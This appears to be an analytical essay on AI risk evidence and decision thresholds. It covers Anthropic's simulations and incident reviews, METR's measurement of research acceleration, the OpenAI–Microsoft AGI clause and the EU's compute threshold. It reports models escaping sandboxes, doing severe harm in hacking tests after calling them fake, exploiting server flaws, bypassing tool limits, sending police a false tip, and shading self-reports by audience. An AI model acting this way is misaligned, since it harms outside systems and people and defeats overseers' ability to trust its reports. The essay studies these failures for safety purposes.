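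Anthropic later built simulations of the incidents. One was a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and another tested whether a model doing ordinary technical work would try to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
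| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did better than Mythos 5, but models that were less reckless in one test were not always less reckless in the other. Sonnet 4.6 did fairly well in the first test and worst of all in the second. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs.

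A third simulation followed parts of the Hugging Face attack, with deliberately easy steps so that it would measure willingness to attack instead of skill. None of the released models attacked, including Mythos 5, which had already broken into real systems. A variant of Opus 4.8 attacked in 38% of runs, after Anthropic had trained it in conditions that encouraged cheating on its tasks. Passing a test based on one company's incident evidently does little to rule out a similar incident at another.

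In the hacking exercise, recognising a test seems to have made behaviour worse, the opposite of what Anthropic saw with Opus 4.6. Whenever Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but treated the people or accounts it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

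They were right, so the percentages may overstate what these models would do to a system they knew to be real. They may also be high because the AI that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But a model that is reckless in simulations is safe only if it can tell when a system is real, and Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, since so much of it takes place in simulated environments.

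Anthropic thought the behaviour in the hacking incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. A month later, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude, in other work, had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or access token, and bypassed the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

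On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). It was one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios, which have little to do with deciding when to leave a web form blank.

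Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic found these cases during a review that began in July, and that the company said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use, where many agents work online. A model may also find it easier to tell that it is being tested when the internet is an imitation.

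### Whether imperfect evidence adds up

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether more powerful AI systems might try to weaken human control or take over completely. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, such as Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

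Developers reply that they don't rely on any one test. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI systems acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic bases its case on its experience with earlier models, what training rewards, how hard it would be to produce a subtly misaligned model by accident, and the results of its alignment assessments. In April it added that it did not think Mythos Preview was good enough at deception to invalidate this evidence.

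Combining evidence can be very effective if the pieces of evidence fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If their failures share a single cause, all three could miss it as much as 20% of the time.

Anthropic's investigation gives some reason to worry about shared causes. The methods its researchers trusted most were reading the model's written reasoning and asking it follow-up questions, and both depend on the model's own account. Mythos 5 changed its account depending on the audience, admitting possible harm in 27% of replies when the question was presented as a private note and 13% otherwise. The researchers also replayed edited records and examined internal calculations, which don't depend on self-reports, but they were less sure how to interpret the results.

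Records of what models have done are a useful addition to tests because they show behaviour directly, so no one has to predict it. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further incidents as severe as the four. Its first search, of about 141,000, had overlooked one of the four, so the larger search may also have missed some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Such a monitor can limit the damage when a test has missed a problem, whatever the reason.

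The two sides partly agree. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of a model in use, and Cotra wants developers to gather far more evidence, even if it is imperfect. They disagree mainly about how much a company can conclude until better tests exist. Cotra thinks the companies' present claims are too broad and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their own conclusions. METR would carry out some of those investigations, so Cotra has a professional interest in the proposal, but publication would let other scientists judge METR's work.

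The incidents favour Cotra's position on broad claims about risk. They are weaker evidence against narrow claims, such as that a particular model rarely attempts a certain kind of sabotage under specific safeguards. Anthropic has moved some way towards narrower claims and more openness. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it clarified that some passages covered only risks from failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. In September it released the transcript of the PyPI attack, so outsiders can check its interpretation against what the model wrote and did.

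## Whether decisions should hang on AGI or on specific thresholds

Companies and governments sometimes commit in advance to act when AI reaches a certain point. These commitments work better when the point is a specific test result, because people can agree on whether it has been reached and what to do next. For example, a hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters could have two pharmacists read 1,000 of them, and have doctors check only one letter in ten if the pharmacists find no more than one serious error. If the hospital instead decided that doctors would stop checking once the model was good enough, the staff would soon argue about whether it was.

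### The AGI clause

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI has no particular consequences. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, however, a great deal of money would have depended on such an announcement, so the contract is a good test of using AGI as a trigger for decisions.

Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its work. OpenAI's public definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, doesn't specify how to count that work or who should count it. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement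 had a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test concerned the ability to earn profits, not profits already earned, so someone would have had to make a forecast. It also had little to do with intelligence, since a modest system might have passed because it had a huge advertising business, and a brilliant one whose discoveries were given away might have failed.

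Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration (OpenAI, 2025). They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and the terms OpenAI (2026) set out no longer mention AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
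|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access for programmers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | On any company's cloud |
| Revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No new term announced |

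The panel addressed Microsoft's worry that AGI would be declared too early, but it left the experts the harder job of recognising AGI. They would have had a definition to apply, since the companies said in February 2026 that the one in their contract had not changed. Even so, the October agreement had already begun to rely on things other than a declaration of AGI. It gave Microsoft a licence that would continue after AGI. It also set limits on computing power, which is much easier to measure than generality, for any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before a declaration.

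In April, the payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the change, citing flexibility, certainty and "greater predictability". It gained the right to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut short OpenAI's payments to it. Both companies might have wanted this deal even if everyone agreed on what AGI was.

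The amendment is therefore weak evidence that AGI is meaningless, but better evidence that it makes a poor contract term, because two companies that had worked with the idea for nearly seven years chose dates instead. Five months later, Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and Microsoft's share of the revenue would have depended on the answer.

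### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Specific thresholds ought to be easier to recognise than AGI. One of the most important thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company whose research suddenly accelerates may produce dangerous models faster than it can prepare safeguards.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which gave two ways to reach this threshold. A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or progress could accelerate until the effective computing power behind the world's best model grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year during that period, so the second trigger was growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold,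 in a year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy that took effect in July 2026 kept the two routes but changed both. The first now requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

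The first route is clearly harder to meet than before. The second is difficult to compare with the old version because Anthropic changed the unit of measurement, but its baseline is now the fastest earlier period instead of an average one. The policy also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

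### How fast is twice as fast

In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was below the threshold, reporting that the model was not close to replacing research staff and had not caused the required acceleration. The August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic still had not designated any model as past the threshold.

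METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR then examined the acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The assessment appeared on 5 November.

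Its main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

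METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, it multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. Although this is less than a doubling, it does not put Anthropic below its threshold, because the policy requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

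The uncertainty in the measurement extends well above and below the threshold of 2. METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called risks from the July models low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who had read the November assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

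These people disagreed far less than people do about AGI. They all knew which quantity to estimate, and their answers were close. But a rule that changes what a company does at 2.0 and not at 1.9 needs a better measurement than anyone had. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so the measurements may get worse.

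### Whether the threshold gave warning

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned public offering, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

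There was good reason to include the word "expect", because an average over the past year is slow to reflect a change in pace. If a company's pace of progress doubled overnight, its average over the past year would be only 1.5 times the old pace after six months and would not reach twice the old pace for a full year. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators" and that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

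Even so, the public got little warning. An earlier filing, on 2 November, said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later the company said it had met it. If METR's more worrying reading is right, Anthropic had already met it by mid-July.

A doubling of the pace of AI progress is also a late point at which to sound an alarm, if Cotra is right that it requires methods to improve two to three times as fast as before. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods of using it. If each normally provides half of the progress, and growth in computing power doesn't speed up, then progress in methods has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to double the total.

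Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, output grows only with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may be multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain some staff report informally. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and a different assumption about experiments would change it considerably. But it shows that a threshold that sounds modest could correspond to a very large change inside a company.

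Expected progress gives earlier warning than observed progress but is harder for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not communicate. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves readers with little beyond the company's conclusion. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

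### Who decided and what followed

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the evidence and announced the result, though its policy provides some checks. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to submit its risk reports to credible outside reviewers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto big advances in capability. The trust can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web discussed the August report.

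The METR assessment was a stronger check than most companies have allowed. However, Anthropic chose to admit METR and kept the right to redact what METR published. A company that expected a bad result could refuse to be assessed.

The consequences were less definite than the threshold. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. According to Zinner, the policy plans that at this stage the company would record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It would also pursue ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' alignment, and try to find weaknesses in its safeguards before outsiders do. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

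A company has an understandable reason not to slow down alone, because a less careful competitor might overtake it. But a threshold gives much weaker protection if the company that crosses it can then decide what it means.

Under the AGI clause, nobody could easily say when AGI had arrived, but the contract specified which rights and payments would then end, and Microsoft had strong reasons to contest an unjustified declaration. Anthropic's threshold concerns something people can at least estimate, but no other party can insist on a particular response. Making a trigger more specific makes it easier to tell when it has been met, but doesn't give anyone else the power to enforce a response.

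### Triggers in law

Governments can impose consequences that a company can't waive, but they need a criterion for doing so that officials can apply to many companies. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Heavier duties apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

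Developers can estimate this number before training begins. A common approximation multiplies a model's parameters by the number of words and word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations,

just under the line. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and fall under the heavier duties. A regulator can check this without deciding whether either model is intelligent. The developer can still argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line.

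In its Code of Practice, the EU asks developers of these models to assess specific dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers have to test because of their models' computing power and generality, but much of what they test for depends on these dangers.

The computing power used to train a model is a much better guide to who should test than to which models are dangerous. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A threshold also doesn't account for differences in what models learned. Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training made it worse at hacking, but would hardly have changed the amount of computation used.

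In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would also depend on size, covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial tests would exempt a university that trained one large model. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may eventually need less computing power, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later. Such a threshold would come closer to measuring the danger, but regulators would face the same measurement disputes that METR and Anthropic had over a factor of 2.

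### The defence of a broad trigger

Supporters of a broad milestone can point out that Anthropic has changed its specific thresholds. In 2024, a model could meet one of them by being able to automate a single entry-level job. By July 2026, it had to be able to replace the entire research staff. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, so a model would probably have met the old threshold much sooner than the new one. Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz calls the company's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

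Thresholds sometimes need to change. The 2024 version required Anthropic to track the effective computing power of the world's best model, which might belong to a competitor. The objection to changing thresholds is stronger when a company relaxes one just as its models approach it, since outsiders can't tell whether the company is fixing a flawed threshold or making an excuse.

Broad milestones like AGI can be changed too. In OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, the meaning of AGI reportedly went from outperforming people at most valuable work to being able to earn about $100 billion, and the companies later removed its role from the agreements. Both companies had to agree to these changes, whereas Anthropic can revise its policy alone. A specific threshold could have the same protection if it were part of a contract with a second party.

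A better argument for breadth is that specific thresholds are based on a list of dangers, and AI that can do research may create new dangers faster than people can add them to the list. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A system that could do all AI research could also work out how to give its successors most of the other abilities that evaluators test for, so automated research is close to a general milestone even though it has a specific name.

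Progress after that point depends on a feedback loop described in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), in which more capable models do more research, which produces still more capable models. Progress accelerates only if the loop is strong enough. If a 10% improvement leads to a 12% improvement in the next round, the gains keep growing, but if it leads to 8%, they fade. Davidson regards METR's findings as moderate evidence for the stronger loop and strong evidence that full automation will come sooner.

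How METR measured the acceleration also supports the case for broad measures. Its main published number came from a general capability index, because no single test could show whether Anthropic's models were improving faster overall. The threshold specifies the pace of progress and its cause, but people need a broad measure to apply it.

Full automation of research would still make a poor trigger by itself. It depends on whether a company is willing to work without human researchers, which the company might not reveal, and by then AI would already be doing most of the work that safeguards were supposed to govern. The rate of progress can give an earlier signal, but only to people who can see a company's unreleased models. In November, Anthropic decided how much of that evidence the public could read.
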